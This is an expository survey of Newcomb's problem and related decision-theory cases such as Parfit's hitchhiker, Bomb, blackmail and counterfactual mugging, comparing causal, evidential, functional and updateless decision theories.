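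He begins with the toxin. Suppose a brain scanner checks for the intention to drink it. If you really decide before midnight, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and what you do tomorrow. Under CDT, you should therefore weigh both effects when deciding, and the reward easily outweighs a short illness. So you decide to drink, and the next day you drink without further thought.

Spohn holds that being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so someone who expects to decide again tomorrow hasn't decided yet. He thinks this is less unusual than it sounds, since people often go to bed with a plan and carry it out in the morning.

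He treats Newcomb's problem the same way. If a chooser's decision comes early enough to influence the predictor, it causes both the forecast and the act, and CDT favours deciding to one-box. The philosopher Ellery Eells had drawn a different diagram, in which an earlier factor influences both the predictor and the decision. On that account, the "tickle" defence applies, and the chooser should two-box.

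Spohn uses smoking to show why the difference matters. In the smoking lesion case, one may as well smoke. But suppose the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by a route that doesn't involve smoking. Then a rational person should not have the desire, and so should not smoke. In his version of Newcomb's problem, the decision is like that desire because it has an important effect of its own.

The argument also applies to transparent boxes, since Spohn allows a single decision to settle a course of action. Before the examination, a chooser might decide to leave the $1,000 if the large box is full. Her decision then helps cause the box to be full, and when she sees the million she leaves the $1,000 without reconsidering.

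In the usual story, however, she hears about the boxes only when she is standing in front of them. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along, and that she discovers this by deliberating. People have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that no polar bears live in Africa, and he thinks they can have such commitments too. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

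Seeing the million gives her some evidence of such a commitment, because a good forecaster found something in her that would lead her to one-box. But it may have found only that she would be easy to persuade, which isn't the same as having decided. If she finds no earlier decision, she is like someone who first makes up her mind with the glass of toxin in front of her. Spohn says that such a person can only decide not to drink, so by the same reasoning the chooser should take both boxes.

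Schwarz reads Spohn as recommending that people bind themselves to one-box before they have any reason to expect a predictor that rewards one-boxers. Schwarz replies that they might just as well meet a predictor that rewards two-boxers. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also supports one-boxing, but does so by adding non-causal knowledge to an ordinary causal model.

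### When the predictor is never wrong

So far the predictor has been very good but fallible. If the chooser knows that it never makes mistakes, and that it follows the full-box rule, she can work out what she is about to do:

1. The predictor fills the large box if and only if she would one-box on seeing it full.
2. The large box is full.
3. So she would one-box on seeing it full.
4. She sees that it is full, so she will one-box.

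She can reach this conclusion before she has made up her mind. Is taking both boxes still an option for her?

Whether the agent can take both boxes depends on which facts we hold fixed. If we hold fixed only facts such as that she is strong enough to lift both boxes and nobody is guarding them, she can. If we also hold fixed that the large box is full and that the predictor is infallible, she can't, because these facts entail that she will leave the small box. A time traveller who goes back to his grandfather's boyhood to kill him is in a similar position. His gun works and his aim is good, but he will somehow fail, because his grandfather lived to have children.

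The stricter sense of "can" would rule out far more than two-boxing. If the laws of nature are deterministic, those laws and the state of the world a century ago together entail everything that anyone does today. If we hold all of that fixed, nobody can do anything except what they actually do. But people plainly have options when they deliberate, so a two-boxer can reasonably use the looser sense and say that the chooser has two options, one of which pays $1,000 more.

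If an agent sees the million and will take only that box, whether she would gain an extra $1,000 by taking both depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine her doing so. Causal decision theory holds the million fixed and gives up the predictor's perfect record, while functional decision theory does the reverse, so each gives up something she knows to be true.

Knowing that she will one-box doesn't give her a reason to do it. She might treat the conclusion as an excuse to stop thinking and take only the large box, in which case the predictor foresaw that she would. If she were instead the sort of person who would take both boxes to prove the argument wrong, the predictor would have left the large box empty, and she could not have concluded that she would one-box.

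With a perfect predictor, nobody who sees a full box follows the advice to take both, so nobody leaves with $1,001,000. An agent can get that amount only if the predictor makes a mistake. The advice may still be right, just as a doctor may be right to warn a roomful of smokers who will all ignore her.

If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, the chooser can't be certain what she will do. Someone who thought she had a 1% chance of one-boxing if she saw a full box should raise this to 50% when she sees the million.

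Yudkowsky and Soares admit they find it tempting to think that an agent "could" defy the prediction and take both boxes. They reply that 99 out of 100 people who would give in to this temptation see an empty box. That is a good reason not to be such a person when the predictor examines you. But the hundredth person can see that her box is full, and she is asking what she would lose by taking both boxes now.

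### A kind of control over the past

Some one-boxers hold that a chooser has a kind of control over what the predictor did, even though she can't cause it. Their argument begins with two identical programs that run on distant computers and receive the same inputs. If one displays a word, the other displays the same word. No signal passes between them, yet a person who was one of the programs could make any word she liked appear on the distant screen by displaying it on her own.

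The next step relies on compatibilism, the view that people can choose freely even if earlier events determined what they would choose. Suppose a woman's state on Monday determines what she does on Friday. If compatibilism is true, she can still choose freely on Friday. Whatever she chooses, it will already have been true on Monday that her state would lead to that choice. In this sense, she has some choice on Friday about what was true on Monday.

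The agent doesn't change the past, because the box is never first empty and then full. But if the world is deterministic, she doesn't change the future in that way either, since there was only ever going to be one future. Her choice still matters to what that future contains, and perhaps control over the past need be no more mysterious than this control over the future.

The idea that an agent can choose to be one of those who are rewarded becomes more tempting with practice. Gary Drescher suggests imagining as many trial runs as you like with play money before the real choice. With a closed box and an excellent predictor, you find the box full every time you take it alone and empty every time you take both boxes. Feints, elaborate reasoning and last-second changes of mind make no difference. After enough rounds, you might feel that you were deciding what the predictor had put in the box.

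A causalist answers that this feeling comes from confusing making something happen with finding out about it. The woman's state on Monday caused her choice on Friday, and her choice had no effect on that state. Arntzenius and colleagues give the same answer about a version of the apple story in which infinitely many advisers, in separate cubicles, each decide whether Eve takes a particular piece. If adviser 37 thinks the others are like him, refusing his piece will make him more confident that they refuse theirs. Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, don't accept this as a reason to refuse, because his choice has no influence on the others. A causalist will add that in the practice rounds, you left $1,000 in play money behind each time you took one box.

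The defender of control can point out that most correlations would not survive this kind of practice. In Nozick's story, the man who is unsure who his father is could not make S his father by choosing scholarship on some trial runs and baseball on others. If he chose on a whim, his choices would soon stop being evidence of who his father is. The predictor, however, still correctly predicts choices made on a whim. This is a real difference between the cases, although a causalist can say it shows only how good the predictor is.

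With transparent boxes, the trial runs go differently. You find the large box empty if you walk in ready to take both boxes on seeing a million, and full if you walk in ready to leave the $1,000. You can still seem to control what you will find. But once you see the million, you know what the predictor did, and taking the small box too can't make the large one empty.

So if this kind of control exists, you exercise it before you look, through the policy you bring. Such control makes one-boxing more attractive when the box is closed, but someone who can see the million needs a further reason to stick to one-boxing. A defender of one-boxing can try to give that reason without claiming that we can control the past, by arguing that people should do whatever they would have wanted to commit themselves to do.

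### If the predictor works by simulating the chooser

A chooser who sees a full box might still affect the real box's contents by ordinary causation if the predictor works by simulating her in enough detail. The predictor shows the simulation a full box before deciding whether to fill the real one, and, as in the closed-box version, she can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real chooser.

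Let s be her credence, or degree of belief, that she is the simulation, and suppose that she cares only about the real chooser's winnings. If she is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If she is the real chooser, one-boxing loses $1,000. CDT therefore favours one-boxing if:

1,000,000s > 1,000(1 − s)

1,001,000s > 1,000

s > 1/1,001

She should leave the $1,000 if she thinks there is more than about a 0.1% chance that she is the simulation.

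The figure assumes that the real chooser will treat the small box the same way whether the large one is full or empty. If she would leave the small box when the large one is full and take it when the large one is empty, filling the large box brings her only an extra $999,000, and the threshold becomes exactly 1 in 1,000.

She needs far less than an even chance of being the simulation, so a slight suspicion that the predictor uses one is enough. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that it does, her credence that she is the simulation is about 0.5%, five times the threshold.

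Suppose a chooser is certain that she would take both boxes. If the predictor simulates her perfectly, the simulation takes both, so the real box stays empty and the real chooser never sees the million. If she does see it, she should conclude that she is the simulation. By this argument, CDT then advises her to take one box after all.

If an agent might be the predictor's simulation, what causal decision theory recommends depends on whom she cares about. A simulated agent can't spend the money, and the predictor may switch her off as soon as she has chosen. If she cares only about herself, one-boxing gains her nothing if she is the simulation and costs her $1,000 if she is real, so the theory recommends two-boxing unless she is certain that she is the simulation.

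The simulation must also give the chooser no clue about whether she is simulated. If a sign on its wall read "simulation", the simulated chooser could take one box for the real chooser's benefit, and the real chooser, seeing no sign, could take both. A predictor aiming for accuracy would therefore leave out such clues.

In *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, Weber (2016) treats the problem as a game between the chooser and the predictor, and reaches a similar threshold. A chooser who values every dollar equally takes one box if her confidence in the predictor is high enough, where this confidence is a probability about which of them moves first. With transparent boxes, a real chooser can't doubt that the predictor moved first, because she can see what it has done. Only a chooser who might be a simulation can see a full box and still think that the predictor has yet to fill the real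 one.

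## Test cases: the desert rescue, the visible bomb and the predictor who rewards two-boxers

One-boxers and two-boxers both look for cases with the same structure as Newcomb's problem but different stakes, in which the other side's answer seems plainly wrong.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The case that helps one-boxers most comes from Derek Parfit. As Yudkowsky and Soares tell it, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. The driver will take her to the city only if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. The agent considers dying as bad as losing $1,000,000. Should she pay once she is safe in the city?

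CDT and EDT both recommend refusing to pay, because paying can now only cost her $1,000. But an agent who follows either theory, and knows what it will recommend in the city, can't honestly promise to pay. If she promises anyway, the driver usually detects the lie and leaves her to die. FDT recommends paying, because when she supposes that her decision procedure's output is "refuse", she also supposes that the driver foresaw this and left her behind.

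Each step corresponds to a step in the transparent Newcomb problem:

| Transparent Newcomb problem | Parfit's hitchhiker |
| --- | --- |
| The predictor forecasts what the chooser would do on seeing a full box | The driver forecasts what the agent would do on reaching the city |
| The predictor fills the large box | The driver gives her a ride |
| The chooser sees the million | The agent is safe in the city |
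| She leaves the $1,000 | She pays the $1,000 |
| She takes both boxes | She keeps the $1,000 |
| She finds the large box empty | She dies in the desert |

The payoffs match too. At 99% accuracy, the average losses are:

Agents who would pay: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990

Agents who would refuse: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

The difference is $979,010. This is exactly the gap between people who one-box only if the large box is full and people who always two-box. (Adding $1,001,000 to each outcome in the desert gives the corresponding outcome with the boxes.)

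Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the desert rescue and the transparent-box problem are equivalent. Yet many people think it rational to pay the driver, while the most common view of the transparent-box problem is that one should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people picture the money when they think about the boxes, and picture dying when they think about the desert. They also mention that keeping the $1,000 means betraying someone who saved your life. In their view, intuitions that change so easily with the framing don't deserve much trust.

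But a moral reason to pay can change what CDT recommends. If the agent would rather lose $1,000 than cheat her rescuer, CDT tells her to pay, because keeping the money is worse by her own standards. Schwarz relies on this point in *On Functional Decision Theory*. If he were designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. Such an agent could pay the driver and still take both boxes.

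The moral reason to pay disappears if the driver is a machine that will burn the $1,000. Someone who would still pay has the same reason to leave the small box behind. Paying the machine seems much less obviously right than paying a person, so the debt to the rescuer probably explains much of the difference.

The cases also differ in timing. The hitchhiker hears the terms before the driver decides, so she can make the kind of resolution that McClennen's theory tells people to keep, but someone who first hears of the predictor when already facing the boxes can't. A lie detector responds to what the agent sincerely expects to do, so if the hitchhiker means to pay but changes her mind in the city, she may get the ride for free. Similarly, someone in Kavka's toxin puzzle could win the million by intending to drink the toxin and then pour it away. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude this by assuming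 that the agents know what they will do.

FDT's verdict depends on how the driver makes her forecast, just as it may depend on whether Newcomb's predictor models the chooser's reasoning or checks for a gene. The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes a predictor that knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. FDT would then most naturally treat the link between choice and prediction as a mere correlation and recommend two-boxing. If the driver chose her passengers by their accents, a follower of FDT would likewise have no reason to pay her.

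Abram Demski, a defender of FDT who commented on MacAskill's draft, doubts that one should always one-box against such a crude predictor. He adds that the correlation may have a deeper source. For example, 10% of Scots might have grown up with a fairy tale that affects how they choose. A Scot who read it might suppose that if she chose differently, the other readers would too. But a change of 10% might not be enough to alter the prediction.

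### The box that is visibly empty

The hitchhiker who pays has been rescued, and the chooser who takes only the full box, leaving the $1,000, has a million dollars. In other cases, an agent who follows the same kind of policy gains nothing from it.

Suppose the predictor follows the both-cases rule, filling the large box only for people who would one-box whatever they saw. An updateless agent adopts the policy of always one-boxing, which earns $990,000 on average if the predictor is 99% accurate.

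Of 1,000 people whose policy is to take only the large box, even when they can see it is empty, about ten will find it empty because the predictor misjudged them. They will leave the $1,000 and get nothing. Under CDT and EDT, they should take the $1,000. An updateless theorist can reply that these ten lose $10,000 between them, while the same policy brings each of the other 990 a million. That is a good reason to have the policy before the predictor makes its forecast, but the ten get none of that money.

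Under Gauthier's later theory, one should carry out a plan only if one ends up better off for having committed to it. This separates this case from the full box. The hitchhiker who pays meets the condition, while the chooser with the empty box doesn't, since she would have had $1,000 without the plan. But anyone who reasons this way will take the $1,000 when the large box is empty, so under the both-cases rule she will usually find it empty. Following Gauthier's condition costs her $979,010 on average.

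Schwarz also asks what would happen if an agent who sees an empty box took only that box. He says the natural answer in English is that she would get an empty box, but Yudkowsky and Soares seem to him committed to saying that she would find a million. He also counts this among the situations where followers of CDT do better than followers of FDT. That is true under the both-cases rule, but under the full-box rule a follower of FDT who sees an empty box also takes the $1,000, so the two do equally well.

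### Bomb

In MacAskill's higher-stakes case, you face two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it, you will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you to find out which box you would choose. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left. If she predicted Left, she put nothing in it. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

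CDT and EDT recommend paying $100 to take Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left. If your decision procedure returned "Left", the simulation would also have returned "Left", and the predictor would not have planted a bomb.

Let D be the amount in dollars that you would give up to avoid dying this way. The expected costs are:

| | Taking Left | Taking Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
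| As a policy, before the prediction | D ÷ 10²⁴ | About $100 |
| On the spot, with the bomb in view | D | $100 |

As a policy, Left is better unless D is more than $10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion dollars). If D is $1,000,000, as in the hitchhiker case, the expected cost of the risk of death is far less than a cent. Once the agent has seen the bomb, Right is better if they would pay more than $100 to stay alive.

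MacAskill thinks that every plausible decision theory should respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest utility. FDT violates this in Bomb. MacAskill answers the objection that nobody should ever be completely certain of a fact about the world by saying that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

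Anyone who takes only the visible million and leaves the $1,000 also violates Guaranteed Payoffs. Bomb therefore raises the same disagreement, but it makes the policy's downside much harder to dismiss.

#### What the simulation sees

Another commenter on MacAskill's post points out that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If it sees no bomb, it takes Left, as anyone would, since Left is then free and harmless. The predictor would then have planted the bomb only by mistake, and her prediction would not have depended on how you respond to a visible bomb. In that case, an updateless agent would take Right, like everyone else.

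FDT recommends Left only if the predictor tests how you respond to a bomb. Bomb then resembles the transparent problem under the empty-box rule, where the agent must be willing to make the worse choice when she sees the worse contents. So a person can leave the $1,000 beside a full box under the full-box rule without being committed to burning to death in Bomb. A defender of FDT as a general theory can't avoid that commitment in the same way, because FDT covers both versions.

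If the simulation does see a bomb, you might be the simulation. In the transparent problem, a 0.1% chance of being simulated was enough for CDT to favour one-boxing, assuming the chooser cared about the real person's winnings. For CDT to favour taking Left in Bomb, the chance would have to be far higher. Suppose you expect to take Right and think you are equally likely to be real or simulated. Taking Left would save the real person $100 if you are simulated, but it would kill you if you are real.

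The commenter adds that someone who cares only about herself should take Right in any case, because a simulation gains nothing from its choice. Updateless decision theory cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world and not to being a particular person within one. The commenter thinks this may be a problem for applying the theory to humans, who plausibly have such values.

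#### The defenders' reply

Demski agrees that you should take Left. Given the problem's probabilities, an agent who would take Left has odds of a trillion trillion to one in favor of keeping both her life and her $100. He compares someone who complains about finding the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at those odds, lost, and now says the bet was irrational. He also thinks that anyone who states a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge policies by how well they do over that whole process, including the outcomes that didn't happen.

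The comparison shows that being someone who would take Left can be a good bet. But a gambler who has lost can't take back his stake, whereas you can still save your life for $100. The predictor is dead, and no one else is left to hold you to the bet.

MacAskill has another objection to judging choices by earlier probabilities. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. It would be silly to order avocado because it once looked better. Demski answers that the best policy by the earlier probabilities is to order whichever you turn out to like, so an updateless agent orders hummus too. This is a good answer for sandwiches, because your response to the taste has no effect on what you taste. It doesn't help with Bomb, where choosing by earlier probabilities conflicts with choosing by current ones.

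*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) tries to refute MacAskill's critique, including his use of Bomb. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that one-boxing must be right if the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. The same premise supports taking Left in Bomb, so it is unlikely to persuade someone who can't believe that Left is right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) suggests that such cases are about something like cooperating with your past self. That makes the motive for taking Left easier to understand, but your past self will be no worse off if you take Right.

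MacAskill proposes applying CDT separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else one might evaluate. He can then say that paying the driver is the wrong act, although someone who would pay is the right sort of person to be. Demski replies that one can evaluate the output of a decision procedure in the same way, and that the best output in Bomb is "Left". Both could be right about these evaluations and still disagree about which one should guide a person who is looking at the bomb.

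### Refusing to pay a blackmailer

A policy that would be disastrous to carry out can still be obviously useful, for example by deterring blackmail. In a case from *On Functional Decision Theory*, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. You know you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't discourage anyone else.

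Under causal decision theory, you should pay a blackmailer, but under functional decision theory you should refuse, because people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz calls the advice to refuse insane, because you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend refusal in a similar case with larger sums. A blackmailer can start a program that will publish damaging information, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each, unless the agent sends $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Let e be the probability that she wrongly predicts this of someone who would refuse. The average losses are:

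Agents who would pay: 1,000

Agents who would refuse: 1,000,000e

Refusing is the better policy if e is below 0.1%. At 0.09%, refusers lose only $900 on average, so Fiona refuses even with the blackmail letter in her hand, knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000. At 0.11%, she pays. (The paper prints 0.011% here, but refusing would be the better policy at that rate.) Her decision therefore depends on how often other refusers get such letters, although the cost to her of each option is the same at both rates.

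A reader commenting on Schwarz's post quotes someone on a forum who argued that the person holding the letter may be only a hypothetical person the blackmailer is thinking about, and that her decision determines whether she is real. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

Schwarz also thinks agents can deter blackmail without FDT. Suppose a man is so proud that he would rather ruin both himself and the blackmailer than submit. Under CDT, he should refuse, because refusing gets him what he most wants, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. Like concern for one's rescuer, pride changes what the agent values without changing the decision theory. Neither motive would make a person leave $1,000 beside a full box. Schwarz accepts this because he thinks people in a world like ours practically never face Newcomb's problem.

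### Newcomb's Revenge

Whether being a one-boxer is profitable also depends on what other predictors one might meet. Schwarz describes a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. It looks like the original problem, with $1,000 visible in the small box and the large box closed, but a demon has tried to find out what you would do in the original problem. It put a million dollars in the large box if it expected you to two-box there, and left the box empty if it expected you to one-box.

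Everyone should take both of the demon's boxes, since the prediction concerned a different choice. If neither the demon nor Newcomb's predictor makes mistakes, the winnings are:

| What the agent would do in Newcomb's original problem | Winnings there | Winnings in Newcomb's Revenge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Followers of EDT and FDT are one-boxers in the original problem, so they get $1,000 from the demon, while followers of CDT get $1,001,000. If the demon asked about the transparent problem instead, followers of EDT would get $1,001,000 as well.

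A reader asked whether a follower of FDT could one-box in the original problem and two-box in Newcomb's Revenge. The follower could, and Schwarz assumes that she does. She still gets only $1,000, because the demon rewards people for what they would do in the original problem.

If someone will face just one of the two problems, being a one-boxer pays better on average when the probability that it is Newcomb's is above about 50.03%. This is the same as the threshold for the predictor's accuracy in the transparent problem, because meeting the demon has the same effect on someone's winnings as meeting a predictor that mispredicts their choice.

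Schwarz says that, without more information about the world, we can't tell which problem we are more likely to face. Another reader replied that people constantly decide whether to trust others by judging their character, whereas vengeful demons are rare. This seems right about trust, since lenders, employers and friends all try to find people who won't take advantage of them, and few people seek out those who will.

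It is less clear that one has to be a one-boxer to benefit. Schwarz answers that real people care about integrity, their reputation and one another, so they can be trustworthy for reasons that CDT recognises. The lender wants a borrower who repays loans, and need not care whether she would take one box or both.

The demon is a particular problem for an updateless agent, who ranks policies by the probabilities she held before she learned which predictor she faces. If she had thought the demon as likely as the ordinary predictor, her best policy would be to take both boxes when she sees the million, even if she now knows she is facing the ordinary predictor. One-boxers who rely on updateless reasoning therefore have to assume that predictors who reward one-boxing are more common than those who reward two-boxing.

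### What makes a problem fair

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a mind reader could reward people for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, and that no decision theory does best in every situation. They claim only that FDT appears to do best in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in "the dilemma at hand".

By this definition, Newcomb's original problem is fair, because the predictor responds only to the choice it expects the agent to make in that problem. Newcomb's Revenge is unfair, because the demon rewards or punishes the agent for what she would do in a different problem. Schwarz considers the two problems completely analogous, since each gives a million dollars to people with a certain disposition.

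Transparent boxes make the definition harder to apply. Under the full-box rule, a chooser who sees an empty box has usually lost the million because of what she would have done on seeing a full one. If seeing an empty box and seeing a full one are separate dilemmas, the predictor has penalized her for her behavior in a different dilemma, as the demon does to one-boxers. The version of the paper that Schwarz refereed also counted the agent's "counterfactual behavior" in the dilemma, which makes the transparent problem fair if the two cases belong to the same dilemma.

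But we could also describe a larger dilemma in which a coin toss decides whether the agent meets the predictor or the demon. Her winnings would then depend only on her policy in that larger dilemma, so the demon would count as fair too. The definition therefore can't exclude the demon without a rule for telling where one dilemma ends and another begins.

Schwarz sees a further ambiguity in the word "depends". A follower of CDT can say that even the original problem is unfair, because the agent's winnings depend partly on the contents of the closed box, which she can't control. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a difficult example of their own, in which somebody makes a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, although the punishment depends only on what people do. Yudkowsky and Soares think the fair comparison would test each agent against her own copy, but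 they don't know how to turn this into a general rule.

MacAskill thinks the argument that FDT does best in a certain class of problems is weak, because nobody can define the class. Demski agrees that the paper should have been more precise, and suggests representing each problem as a tree of chance events and choices for a single player. An updateless agent picks the best strategy for the whole tree, even if that strategy requires a choice that looks bad once she reaches it. Demski thinks no unfair problem can arise in this setting.

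Demski's proposal gives a clear sense in which updateless agents do best, but it doesn't settle whether one should judge a choice by the whole tree or from the point one has reached. It also changes the demon case, because if the demon simulates the agent in Newcomb's problem, that simulated choice is part of the tree. When the demon is the only predictor in the tree, the best strategy is to two-box in Newcomb's problem as well.

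### Counterfactual mugging

In the empty-box, Bomb and blackmail cases, an agent suffers for her policy only when someone has mispredicted her. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) introduced a case in which she suffers for it even though the prediction is correct. The case is Dai's coin-toss example with heads and tails swapped. The coin has landed tails, and a perfect predictor asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have paid you $10,000, provided that you would have paid on tails.

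Before the toss, being someone who would pay was worth $4,950 on average, but after it, paying costs $100 and brings nothing. Nesov rules out the usual ways of avoiding this conflict. You hear about the game only after the coin has landed, so you can't commit yourself beforehand, and you will never meet the predictor again. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, different outcomes can occur in different branches of reality, so you might be paying to benefit another version of yourself, but Nesov stipulates that this coin lands tails in almost all branches.

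According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, one should refuse to pay under CDT and EDT but pay under updateless decision theory, and the verdict of timeless decision theory seems undefined. Yudkowsky has argued for paying if the offer keeps recurring, because paying makes a future $10,000 more likely. In that case, according to the wiki, paying seems right under CDT too. According to an entry on LessWrong, the forum where Nesov's case appeared, most people say they would pay if they imagine the predictor as a regular part of their surroundings. Those answers don't show what they think of Nesov's one-time offer.

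Someone could consistently leave $1,000 beside a full box and refuse to pay here. The one-boxer has received a million dollars because of her policy, but the person whose coin landed tails has received nothing. Under Gauthier's condition, the one-boxer may keep to her plan and the other person should keep her $100. People who follow this condition give up an average of $4,950 per game.

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks why you should give each side of the coin a probability of 0.5 in that average. Its answer is that the predictor said the coin was fair, so each side has that probability until you hear the result. To justify paying, then, you have to reason as though you had heard about the coin but not how it landed.

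It isn't obvious why you should start from there. If the result was already determined, someone who started with enough knowledge of physics would have given tails a probability of 1 and seen no advantage in being a person who pays. The advice to pay therefore depends on how much of your knowledge you set aside. The transparent problem is less sensitive to this choice. An agent who sets aside only what she saw in the box already has a reason to favour one-boxing, because the predictor filled it according to her policy rather than a coin toss.
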